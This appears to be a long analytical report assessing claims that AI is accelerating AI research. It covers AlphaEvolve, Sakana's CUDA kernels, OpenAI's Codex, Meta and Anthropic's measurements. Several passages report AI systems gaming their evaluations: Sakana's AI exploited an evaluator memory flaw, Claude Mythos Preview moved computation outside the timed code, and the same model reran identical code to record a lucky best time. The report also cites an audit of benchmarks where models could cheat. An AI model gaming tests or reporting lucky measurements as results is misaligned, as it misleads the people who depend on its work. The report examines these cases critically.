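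Kilpatrick also hinted that improvements can compound, citing recent versions of Gemini, developed a few weeks apart, as a sign that improvement can speed up. This is weak evidence, because a company might release models more often for reasons other than faster development, such as putting out smaller updates or responding to pressure from competitors. (Kilpatrick acknowledged that people criticized Google when its results fell short of high expectations.) Release dates also don't measure how much better each version was, or how many people and chips it took to build.

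In mid-September, before Google had released Gemini 4, Kilpatrick hoped that the benefits of using AI in research would show up in the model and help Google catch up with its rivals. Kilpatrick, a Google DeepMind employee who believed in the loop, was therefore still waiting to see its effect on the company's most important model. He also called Gemini 4 the company's largest and most ambitious run so far of pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from text. Larger training runs tend to produce better models, so a better Gemini 4 would not by itself show that AI had improved the research.

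Google DeepMind researchers had also presented Dream-RSI, a system whose name refers to recursive self-improvement. According to Playtech, it lets AI agents learn from records of their own past exploration. It builds simulators from those records to test thousands of exploration strategies without repeating every expensive experiment in the real world.

In principle, this is closer to recursive self-improvement than the Gemini kernel is, because it aims to improve how the agents search. The risk is that a strategy works well only in a simulator built from old searches. A swap test on new problems would show whether the agents had become better at searching.

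### Kavukcuoglu's interview

Koray Kavukcuoglu succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026. He knew the 2025 result well because, according to the white paper, he and Dean had reviewed the work on the Gemini kernel. In late November he gave an interview to the Financial Times, and other outlets mostly paraphrased what he said about self-improvement.

News reports agree that Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with progress in the models, but they differ on how much. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports him as saying that self-improvement "is driving the recent leap" in the models' capabilities. According to Mint, he attributed both the performance gains and the faster pace of development to advances in recursive self-improvement. *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), from the Hong Kong technology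 site unwire.hk, reports that he credited it with only part of the progress. So does Xataka's Spanish report *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, which lists other causes. The more cautious reports are probably right, given how much else he mentioned.

Kavukcuoglu talked about Google's control of the whole development chain, from chips and data centers to models and products. Xataka also reports him saying that Gemini 4's improvements came in good part from investments and bets Google DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier, and that there had been no big, sudden change. According to Mint, he told the Financial Times that Sergey Brin's daily work with the researchers had sharpened the company's focus.

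These causes may overlap with self-improvement. For example, one of the bets could have been to have AI do more of the research. But a delay of six or seven months is normal for an AI laboratory, so ordinary research planning could have produced the same pattern. At the I/O conference in 2025, Hassabis had described putting a lot of effort into ideas that might pay off "six months or a year down the line".

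Kavukcuoglu did not say how much of the progress he attributed to self-improvement. unwire.hk notes that the interview gave neither the size of the effect nor the full training process, and Xataka notes that he did not explain how Google applies the technique. Without those details, it is unclear whether he meant that AI wrote much of the code, generated training data, found better training methods, or did all of these.

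Kavukcuoglu was clearer about autonomy, saying that Google would never give up human oversight entirely because of the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system. That is a commitment about the future and doesn't establish how much people do today. unwire.hk adds that nothing in the interview implies that Gemini can develop the next model on its own. Mint's headline that Google's models "are improving themselves" is a stronger claim than Kavukcuoglu seems to have made.

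Of the four levels, he was claiming at least assistance and a closed loop, since AI had helped to build Gemini 4 and Gemini 4 would presumably help with its successor. He also credited self-improvement with faster releases, which suggests compounding. But Gemini 4's four models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, belong to one generation, and Google designed them for different uses. Releasing them within a few months doesn't show that Google can develop a new generation faster than before, let alone that each generation speeds up the next.

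The claim also appears to conflict with Google DeepMind's report on Argon from a few weeks earlier, which found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. But AI could have made the models better without speeding up the research, perhaps by improving the training data. The effect could also have grown after Argon, or Kavukcuoglu could have had internal measurements that the report did not include. He doesn't appear to have addressed the discrepancy.

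Google had commercial reasons to present its progress favorably. Xataka reports that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis had written Gemini off in August. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had also recently lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day because investors were worried about its plans to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026. A leap that comes from self-improvement is more reassuring to investors than one that comes from a very large training run, because it sounds as though it will continue. Kavukcuoglu may still be right, but Google's commercial interest is a reason to want numbers that support the claim.

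### What the 2025 figures can support

News reports have tended to fill in the missing details with AlphaEvolve's results. Playtech cited the 23% and 1% figures after Kilpatrick's remarks, and Xataka mentioned the 23% as a precedent for what Kavukcuoglu described. The figures show that an AI system found an improvement that Google then used to train Gemini, so Kavukcuoglu's claim has a real precedent, but they can't establish that the same kind of process produced Gemini 4's gains.

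One reason is that the saving is small. A 1% saving would shorten a 90-day training run by less than a day, which could not by itself cut the time between releases from months to weeks. Google may have made many similar improvements since 2025, and together they could matter much more. But then those improvements would be the evidence for Kavukcuoglu's claim, and Google has not quantified them.

The two claims also require different measurements. Google's researchers could measure AlphaEvolve's contribution to the kernel by timing the kernel with the old rule and the new one. The same comparison isn't possible for Gemini 4, because nobody has a version that the same team built in the same months without AI assistance. Google could partly measure AI's contribution by giving comparable research tasks to teams with and without AI, or by recording which changes to the training process came from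 AI and testing what happens without them. It has published neither for Gemini 4.

Kohli has stressed a related difficulty. According to Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, a summary and transcript of an interview with him, the critical question for anyone hoping to use such systems is whether they can find "a trustworthy function evaluator". A kernel can be evaluated by its running time, but there is no comparable measure for choosing a research direction, and the result may not be clear until months later.

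The closest thing to a precedent from 2025 is the engineering time that AlphaEvolve saved, because Kilpatrick and Kavukcuoglu were talking about how quickly a laboratory can work. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve cut weeks or months of kernel tuning to days, but this was a single task that a computer can score automatically. A similar speedup across most of AI research would be remarkable.

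## What have other developers claimed, and on what evidence?

In February 2025, three months before Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the Tokyo startup Sakana AI reported that AI had written faster kernels. It claimed much larger speedups than DeepMind later did, but had to correct the claim within days. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have since made broader claims about AI helping to build AI. Of these companies, Anthropic has published the most evidence and has been the most open about the evidence's weaknesses.

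### Sakana AI's kernels

Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer used language models to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. It took code written with PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, translated each operation into a CUDA kernel, then searched for faster versions, much as AlphaEvolve does. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes Sakana's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch's own kernels. Speedups that large would be extraordinary, because specialists have spent years tuning the code that PyTorch relies on.

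Sakana also published the kernels and their scores. The original paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, 2025), called this archive "A Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset". Lange hoped others would use it to train open-source models to write better CUDA code.

Because the kernels were public, outsiders could run them. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025), one user found that Sakana's AI had made the code three times slower. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle error in the code and noticed that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with very different results, which should have been a warning.

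The main problem was a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory. Sakana admitted that its AI had exploited this flaw, so that some kernels passed without a real correctness check. The technology site Hackster quotes the full statement, which includes an apology, in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). For example, suppose an evaluator computes the right answer with trusted code and leaves it in the chip's memory. A kernel that computes nothing could return that answer, pass the check and appear to be extremely fast.

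Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, then told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results put the real gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. A 100% gain means twice the speed, which is a fifth of the lowest figure in the "10-100x" range.

In September, Sakana's researchers published a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which faulted existing benchmarks for "exploitable loopholes" and for tests that are too similar to each other. They built a stricter benchmark, and their system still produced kernels that beat PyTorch's on some of its practical tasks. These include both halves of a training step: the forward pass, which makes a prediction, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model. The abstract no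 longer includes the claim of 10 to 100 times the speed.

### What an automatic score can hide

This kind of error is more dangerous in an automatic search than in ordinary programming, because the search keeps whatever scores highest. A real improvement to a well-tuned kernel might make it 20% faster, but a kernel that skips the work can look 100 times faster. A single loophole can therefore fill the top of the list with bad kernels, and the largest speedups need the most checking. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the same problem in training, where a model can earn a high reward in a way its developers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking.

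Loopholes remain common in benchmarks for AI agents. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five such benchmarks and found that leading models could cheat on 323 of them (16%) when given only the task description.

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) screened kernels from Sakana's archive of roughly 30,000 before comparing them with its own. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the code of Sakana's fastest supposedly correct kernel. If it gamed the test or only called PyTorch's existing operations, they moved on to the next fastest. They did not rerun the kernels that passed, so their comparison still relies on the speedups Sakana reported.

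Google's kernel result is less vulnerable to this problem because AlphaEvolve could change only how the kernel divided up the multiplication, and Google later used the kernel in production. But the problem can still affect AlphaEvolve, as the simulator flaw in the ArchAgent work showed.

Some news reports described Sakana's result as a speedup of AI training. That would not follow even if every kernel had been correct, because each kernel accounts for only part of a training run.

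The AI CUDA Engineer is at most evidence of assistance. According to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Sakana tried models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and nothing suggests that those companies used Sakana's kernels to train them. Clark nevertheless expected this kind of work to compound, with smarter systems designing better kernels that would make their successors cheaper to train. He also predicted that at least one AI-optimized CUDA kernel would be in wide use by the end of 2025. The kernel Google announced three months later came close to fulfilling that prediction, but it ran on Google's TPUs rather than Nvidia's chips.

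Sakana has since set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the company's earlier work in the area but omits the AI CUDA Engineer. Some of the listed projects are arguably closer to self-improvement than faster kernels, because they change how a model learns and not only how quickly. In one, a language model invented a method for training models on people's preferences. In another, a search produced a new formula for spreading work evenly among the parts of a model.

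Sakana AI places full recursive self-improvement, where agents write and verify the code of the models they run on, in a later phase of its plan. It also acknowledges that it has seen "self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment". The company is recruiting for the laboratory and presents self-improvement on modest computing budgets as a way for Japan to compete, so it stands to gain if people believe the approach works.

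### OpenAI's "larval" self-improvement

OpenAI's public position has changed a good deal. *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn't plan to do recursive self improvement* quotes Nate Silver's 2024 book *On the Edge*, in which Altman, the company's chief executive, calls self-improving AI "really scary" and says OpenAI isn't pursuing it.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that existing tools would help people find new scientific insights and build better AI systems. He granted that this was not the same as an AI system "completely autonomously updating its own code", but he called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Fortune (2025) took him to mean researchers using AI to develop more capable AI, which seems right. On that reading, he was claiming that AI was already helping researchers and predicting that more would follow.

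His evidence was that "we already hear from scientists" that AI has made them two or three times more productive. He did not name the scientists, explain how they had estimated this or say whether any worked on AI. The rest of his argument is conditional: if AI lets people do a decade of research in a year or a month, progress will be much faster.

Altman mentioned other loops, such as AI earning money that pays for more data centers. This loop is real, but it doesn't require AI to contribute to AI research, since a model that was useless for writing training code could still bring in the money for a larger successor. The loop also makes self-improvement harder to measure, because a company with growing revenue and computing power should produce better models anyway.

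OpenAI made a more specific claim on February 5, 2026, when *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* described the new coding model as the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". The development team used early versions of the model to debug its own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results.

The examples vary in how closely they relate to creating a model. OpenAI's researchers used Codex to monitor the training run, track patterns in it and propose fixes, work that could directly improve the model. Engineers used it to adapt the software around the model and to find out why users were seeing strange errors. Codex also adjusted the number of chips to match demand during the launch, which is useful but happened after the model had been created.

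OpenAI reports a "powerful acceleration" of its teams but gives no number for it. It also says the new model runs 25% faster for users, which it attributes to better infrastructure, but it does not say whether Codex found any of the improvements. The model did better than its predecessor on most of the benchmarks OpenAI listed, but it is unclear how much Codex contributed to this.

Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) calls headlines such as "Codex built itself" an overstatement, since other software companies already use AI for the same kinds of jobs. This is a fair criticism of the word "creating", but it doesn't rule out a closed loop. OpenAI used early versions of a model to improve the training of later ones, whereas a software company that debugs its website with AI doesn't improve the AI. If the account is accurate, the loop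 closed within the development of a single model, which is much faster than the months that Google DeepMind estimated for AlphaEvolve. OpenAI has not shown how much the early versions improved the later ones, and it made the claim while launching a coding product that the claim helps to advertise.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". The name suggests a system that does research tasks under supervision, which would be broader assistance than debugging but well short of autonomy. Unlike senior researchers, interns also work on what other people assign them. Judging the system's effect on OpenAI's progress would require knowing how often its results are usable and how much staff time goes into directing it and checking its work.

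### Meta's "glimpses"

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the boldest claim and offered the least support for it. He wrote in a July 2025 letter that Meta had "begun to see glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff* (prinz, 2026) quotes the remark as one of several that followed Altman's essay.

Taken literally, "improving themselves" suggests more than assistance, and possibly some autonomy. But in that sentence Zuckerberg doesn't identify a system or say what improved or by how much. His words could describe either an agent that rewrites its own code or engineers who use a chatbot to clean training data. According to prinz, people have usually assumed that such statements mainly reflect how fast AI models are improving in general. If that assumption is right, Zuckerberg may not have been referring to any particular discovery.

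In July 2026, a year after the letter, Zuckerberg said that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. This suggests that whatever self-improvement he saw in 2025 had not become a rapid loop at Meta. It doesn't contradict the letter, because systems can improve themselves a little and still fall short of expectations. When he wrote the letter, Meta was hiring expensive researchers for a new superintelligence laboratory, and signs of self-improvement would have helped to justify the cost.

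### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, makes a much longer case than the others. Its authors, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (who wrote the newsletter on Sakana), define recursive self-improvement as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor. They write that "we are not there yet" and that recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable, but also that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work.

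One of the main pieces of evidence is a test that Anthropic runs on every new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast.

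Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, describe the task in more detail. According to the card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the starting code trains a small language model using only a CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. Anthropic compared Claude with an expert's solution that ran 4 times as fast as the starting code. Opus 4 averaged a speedup of 2.993 times and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.875, although the best attempts of both models beat the expert's solution. In the card for Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic reports average speedups of 16.53 for Claude Opus 4.5, 34 for Opus 4.6 and 51.91 for Mythos Preview.

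Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times the starting speed, and describes Claude as having gone "from super helpful to superhuman" at this kind of work. "Superhuman" is reasonable when compared with what a person can do in a day. However, Anthropic doesn't report how far an expert would get in a month, so the results don't show that Claude can beat the best solution people could write.

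The scores are good evidence that later Claude models are much better at speeding up a given program, because every model started from the same code. If the starting code had varied, scores could have risen simply because later models got code that was easier to improve.

This setup resembles the swap test that Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose, since an older and a newer system start from the same code. It differs in its output, because Claude produces a faster small training program, and nobody has shown that this program helps to build the next Claude. The test therefore measures an ability that a closed loop would need, but does not show that the loop has closed.

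### Why 52 times is not a saving in production

Anthropic warns in a footnote that Claude's 52-fold speedup "should not be read as a real-world training speedup", because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A real speedup of that size would cut a 90-day training run to less than two days.

If the starting code used only one of a processor's 16 cores, spreading the work across all of them could make the code run up to 16 times as fast. The code for training a leading model already uses every chip its engineers can get, so no similar gain is available. Obvious waste generally shrinks as people put more effort into a program.

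A speedup multiple means little by itself. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also reports on a kernel task where a 200-fold speedup is equivalent to eight hours of human work, while on the training task four to eight hours of work gets a person only a 4-fold speedup. A developer could therefore report a much larger speedup by choosing a less efficient starting point.

The hardware is different too. A leading laboratory trains on thousands of specialized chips that constantly exchange data, and it loses some running time waiting for the network or recovering from failures. A small program on a CPU has few of these problems. The laboratory's engineers also have to be confident that a faster method won't harm the model after weeks of training, which a quick correctness check can't establish.

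Mythos Preview also found a way to cheat on this task. In some attempts, it moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured little more than looking up a finished answer. The exploit is similar to Sakana's, but Anthropic found it before publishing. Anthropic excluded every flagged attempt from the scores and had people check the highest-scoring attempts.

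In a subtler case, a staff member asked Mythos Preview to optimize some other code. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. The code typically took about 7.58 microseconds, and the model recorded a run of 7.473 as its "NEW BEST". Chance alone produced that 1.4% difference, which is larger than the 1% saving that Google reports for Gemini's training. The two figures measure different things, but the episode shows why developers need repeated measurements to confirm a small saving, and why the best run is a poor guide to the typical one.

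### Anthropic's evidence from its own staff

Anthropic has also tried to measure Claude's effect on everyday work. It reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

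Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* challenges this number, pointing out that it isn't clear what the 4 means. One straightforward interpretation is that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff worked four times as fast. A gain that large would imply much faster AI progress than the author expects. Faster work on individual tasks also may not speed up the whole laboratory by the same amount, because researchers may still have to wait for computing power. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic itself puts the effect on overall progress at less than a factor of two.

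The same card reports that in the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff said it had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real contribution, but one that was smaller than first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it looked only into positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed. Still, if people inside a laboratory can misjudge this at first, similar claims from companies that haven't reported such a follow-up warrant caution.

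Anthropic's best evidence for autonomy comes from a research project on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score measures how much the supervised model closes the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Claude agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and Anthropic reports that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models".

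Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, a conservative reading of this evidence implies "compounding acceleration". It reasons that people would set directions while Claude did the rest, so each person could steer far more work. This is a good argument that the laboratory would speed up, but it doesn't show that the gains would compound. A company could triple its speed by handing routine work to Claude and then stay at that speed. For the gains to compound, the faster laboratory would have to build models that speed it up further, by enough to make up for any new bottleneck. Anthropic already has one bottleneck, because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

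Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that AI building AI had sped up progress. This is a stronger claim than saying that Claude helps staff finish tasks sooner, and neither the training-code task nor the staff survey can show whether it is true. Anthropic has a commercial reason to make the claim, because it sells Claude as a coding tool. It also has a political reason, because it wants developers and governments to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and that option seems more urgent if self-improvement is close.

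## Is a saving of about 1% too small to matter?

The simplest objection to calling these results the start of recursive self-improvement is that they are too small. AlphaEvolve's two measured system-wide savings at Google were 0.7% of data-center capacity and 1% of Gemini's training time. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls several-fold every year, so a one-time saving of around 1% can't noticeably change the pace of AI progress.

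The numbers mostly support the argument that a saving of about 1% is too small to matter, at least for the kernel itself. The argument is less convincing against replies that don't depend on the 1%, especially the claim that AlphaEvolve saves scarce engineering time.

### What 1% is worth in days

If a training run takes 1% less time, the same chips can do 1/0.99, or about 1.0101, times as much training. One can convert this into days of ordinary algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the number of days it takes to grow by a factor of 1.0101 is

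365 × ln(1.0101) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that efficiency roughly triples each year. At that rate, the kernel's 1% saving was worth about 3.3 days of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated a sixfold increase each year, which makes the saving worth about 2 days. Google may have rounded the 1%, but even a 1.5% saving would be worth only about 5 days if efficiency triples each year.

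These researchers measure algorithmic progress by counting the arithmetic operations in a training run, which is about 6 × N × D for a model with N parameters trained on D pieces of text. The new kernel performs the same operations in less time, so by this measure it isn't algorithmic progress, and its effect is closer to having 1% more chips.

The saving looks even smaller when the chips that developers keep adding are counted too. The 2024 paper cites an earlier finding that the computing power used in training had doubled about every six months. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress each year, this multiplies a developer's effective computing power by about 12 a year. At that rate, a 1% saving equals about a day and a half of progress.

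The saving is also a one-time gain. Google can use the faster kernel in every later run, so each later model could arrive a few days sooner than it otherwise would have. But the time between models stays the same, so the pace doesn't increase.

### Where the yearly estimates come from

The 3.3 days and the 2 days are only as good as the growth rates behind them, and those are very uncertain.

For the 2024 estimate, Ho's team at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and their co-authors collected results on how well more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They then fitted a formula in which a model predicts better if it is larger or trains on more text, and each passing year has the same effect as increasing both. According to the formula, the computing power needed for a given result halved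 every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Across that interval, the kernel's saving equals 2 to 6 days of this progress.

The true range could be wider. Developers adopted better methods and larger training runs at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The formula also assumes that every laboratory's methods are equally good at any given time. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, acknowledges that this assumption is false and cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. At a ninth of the estimated rate, the kernel would be worth about a month of progress.

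The 2025 estimate uses a broader measure of performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so the comparison shows how much capability improves with more computing power. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms.

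Each family has only four models, and the estimate depends heavily on which family is used. The first two give about 5 and 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50. At 50 times a year, a 1% saving equals less than a day of progress. At 1, there would be no algorithmic progress, so any saving would look large by comparison.

Other estimates disagree too, partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running a model at a given level of performance, removes the effect of cheaper hardware, and finds an improvement of about 3 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with the 2024 estimate and with a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The three numbers are close, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the cost of running a model can fall faster than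 the cost of training one.

At the high end, MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities is falling. Catching up is probably easier than reaching a new level of capability, because developers can train a small model on a larger one's outputs.

Ho's best guess in 2026 was 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That figure includes gains from better training data and from the tuning that follows the main run. At that rate, the kernel is worth about 1.6 days of progress. He warns that his guess might change depending on "what I had for breakfast that morning", and the evidence does seem too weak to support a firm estimate.

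Still, the objection doesn't depend on a precise rate. By most of these estimates, the kernel gained between one day and one week. Only a correction like Whitfill's would make the gain noticeable, and even a one-time gain of a month would be far too small to amount to an intelligence explosion.

### A small share of a large bill

Google DeepMind's case for the 1% was largely about money. It argued in the announcement that because training uses so much computing power, "every efficiency gained translates to considerable savings". VentureBeat put "saved millions in computing costs" in its headline. Google DeepMind gave no sum in the announcement or the white paper, but millions is plausible. If Google spent $1 billion a year on computing power for Gemini's training runs, a 1% saving would be worth $10 million a year, and the search for the kernel rule took only days.

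The scheduling rule may well be worth more, because it applies to the whole fleet. For every million machines of the same size, recovering 0.7% is like getting 7,000 extra machines without having to buy or power them. Alphabet planned to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other projects, according to Mint, so its engineers have good reason to pursue very small percentages. (One can't simply take 1% of the $205 billion, since much of it has nothing to do with training Gemini.)

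The evidence for economic value has grown since 2025. Google DeepMind reports in its May 2026 overview that the logistics company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to make its routes 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 kilometers a year. Although useful to FM Logistic, this improvement does not advance AI development.

So the reply is right about money but doesn't answer the skeptics, who are talking about pace. If Google spent its savings on more chips for Gemini, it would only turn the 1% back into computing power, which the 3.3 days already include.

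### Weeks of expert work in days

AlphaEvolve also saved experts' time, which the skeptics' calculation leaves out. Google DeepMind says tuning the kernel took days instead of weeks or months of expert work. If a lack of expert time is holding a laboratory back, that saving could matter much more than the 1% saving in chip time.

Suppose researchers want to try a new model design on a new chip, and have to wait three weeks for engineers to write an efficient kernel. If AlphaEvolve can find one in three days, the project starts 18 days sooner, which is more than five times the 3.3 days that the faster kernel saved. If the engineers needed the "several months" mentioned in Google DeepMind's white paper, the difference would be larger. The white paper describes writing such rules by hand as a major bottleneck and mentions new hardware as one reason to automate the work.

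However, a project often doesn't have to wait for a better kernel. Google already had a kernel with a rule designed by experts, so it could train Gemini in the meantime and lose only 1% of the training time. The benefit then is that engineers can do other work. How much this helps depends on how much of a laboratory's work is kernel tuning. If tuning takes up 2% of the technical staff's hours, eliminating it frees only that 2%. Google hasn't published that share, or said whether any Gemini project was waiting for a kernel.

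People also still do some of the work. InfoQ's *AlphaEvolve generally available* (2026) quotes JetBrains, a maker of programming tools that has used AlphaEvolve, as saying that engineers are still responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release, and that "the search space is what gets smaller." This suggests that comparing weeks of expert work with days of search overstates the saving, unless the days include preparing the evaluator and checking the result.

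The evidence since 2025 tends to support Google DeepMind's claim but is mostly indirect. The best example from AlphaEvolve is the search for cache policies, which Gupta and colleagues estimated was 3 to 5 times faster than a search by people. InfoQ also describes a discussion among programmers after Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, used a similar approach on its code. One commenter said that some people were sure it would never work for them, while others had watched "months of my life accomplished in an hour". This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the time saved varies enormously from task to task.

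The evidence that AI helps with programming in general is better. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarizes a July 2026 analysis by Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They found that the share of working days on which contributors merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This suggests that AI is saving experts time on large pieces of work. But it doesn't mean the contributors became four times as productive, since the share counts only days with unusually demanding code. People who build an AI coding tool are also likely to be among its heaviest users.

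This reply is the most relevant to the pace of AI progress, because a laboratory that gets more done with the same staff can make discoveries sooner, including ones worth far more than 1%. But nobody has measured how much sooner, and the effect will be small if researchers spend most of their time waiting for computing power rather than for engineers.

### Larger savings, and more of them

Defenders can also rightly point out that the kernel was an early result and does not limit what AI systems will find later. Some discoveries have been very valuable, including the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that it reduced the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of about 7, although their interval runs from 3 to 46. A factor of 7 is equivalent to nearly two years of progress at a rate of 3 times a year, or to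 almost 200 separate savings of 1%.

AI systems have already achieved savings larger than 1% outside the leading laboratories. Klarna, for example, reported that one doubled its training speed. Doubling the speed of Gemini's training would be worth over seven months of progress by the same calculation, though Gemini's training probably has much less room for improvement than Klarna's did.

Google has not published an end-to-end saving for Gemini larger than the original 1%. Anthropic's 52-fold speedup was on a test program, and OpenAI gave no figure for its own training. Either company may have kept larger savings private.

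Google DeepMind's May 2026 overview lists neural network building blocks and synthetic data generation among the areas where AlphaEvolve has been useful. Work in these areas could eventually matter more than work on kernels, because progress in either could let a model learn more from the same number of operations. Ho suspects that better data accounts for much of the measured progress in AI efficiency. The overview gives no figures for either area, so for now it shows only that Google is using AlphaEvolve on the right kind of problem.

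Finally, many small savings could add up. Buntz (2025), in *Why Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve incremental math and server wins could signal future R&D payoffs*, saw the early results as a preview of a future in which such algorithms "compound into major scientific and commercial payoffs". By "compound", Buntz seems to mean only that the gains accumulate.

Small savings could speed up progress just by accumulating, but it would take a lot of them. If Google cut Gemini's training time by a further 1% every month for a year, training efficiency would rise by about 13%. If efficiency ordinarily triples each year, this additional gain would speed up progress by about 11%. To double the pace, Google would need about 109 such savings a year, or roughly two a week. Under Amdahl's law, they would also have to come from different parts of the training process.

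Past progress gives some reason to doubt that small improvements will be enough. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computing power, to the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. The other innovations contributed little. Ho cautions that the researchers ran only small experiments and extrapolated to runs about 100,000 times larger, and the study didn't test faster kernels. But if the result holds for large runs, an AI system that finds hundreds of small improvements could contribute less than one that finds a single new design.

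## Do gains on automatically scored problems carry over to AI research as a whole?

Many skeptics doubt that a search like AlphaEvolve's could find an advance as important as the Transformer. AlphaEvolve tests thousands of candidates, so it needs an evaluator that is fast, uses little compute and is hard to game. Much of AI research has no such evaluator. Nobody can write a program that scores whether a question is worth asking, an idea is promising, or an interpretation of an unexpected result is right. The skeptics conclude that success at optimization is weak evidence that AI can automate research.

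This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. AI agents have since done well on AI research problems whose scores take longer to measure and are noisier than a kernel's running time. But they still did badly in the most direct test so far of research that has no score.

### A narrow slice of problems

Ernest Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, set out his doubts in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* less than three weeks after AlphaEvolve was announced, though some of what he read impressed him. Google DeepMind's earlier matrix-multiplication system, AlphaTensor, had turned out to be a dead end, and FunSearch had succeeded on only four problems when it was announced. AlphaEvolve had beaten the best known solutions to 13 mathematical problems and improved several of Google's own systems, which convinced Davis that the approach was more widely useful. The savings at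 Google also impressed him, although he said he had too little information to evaluate them.

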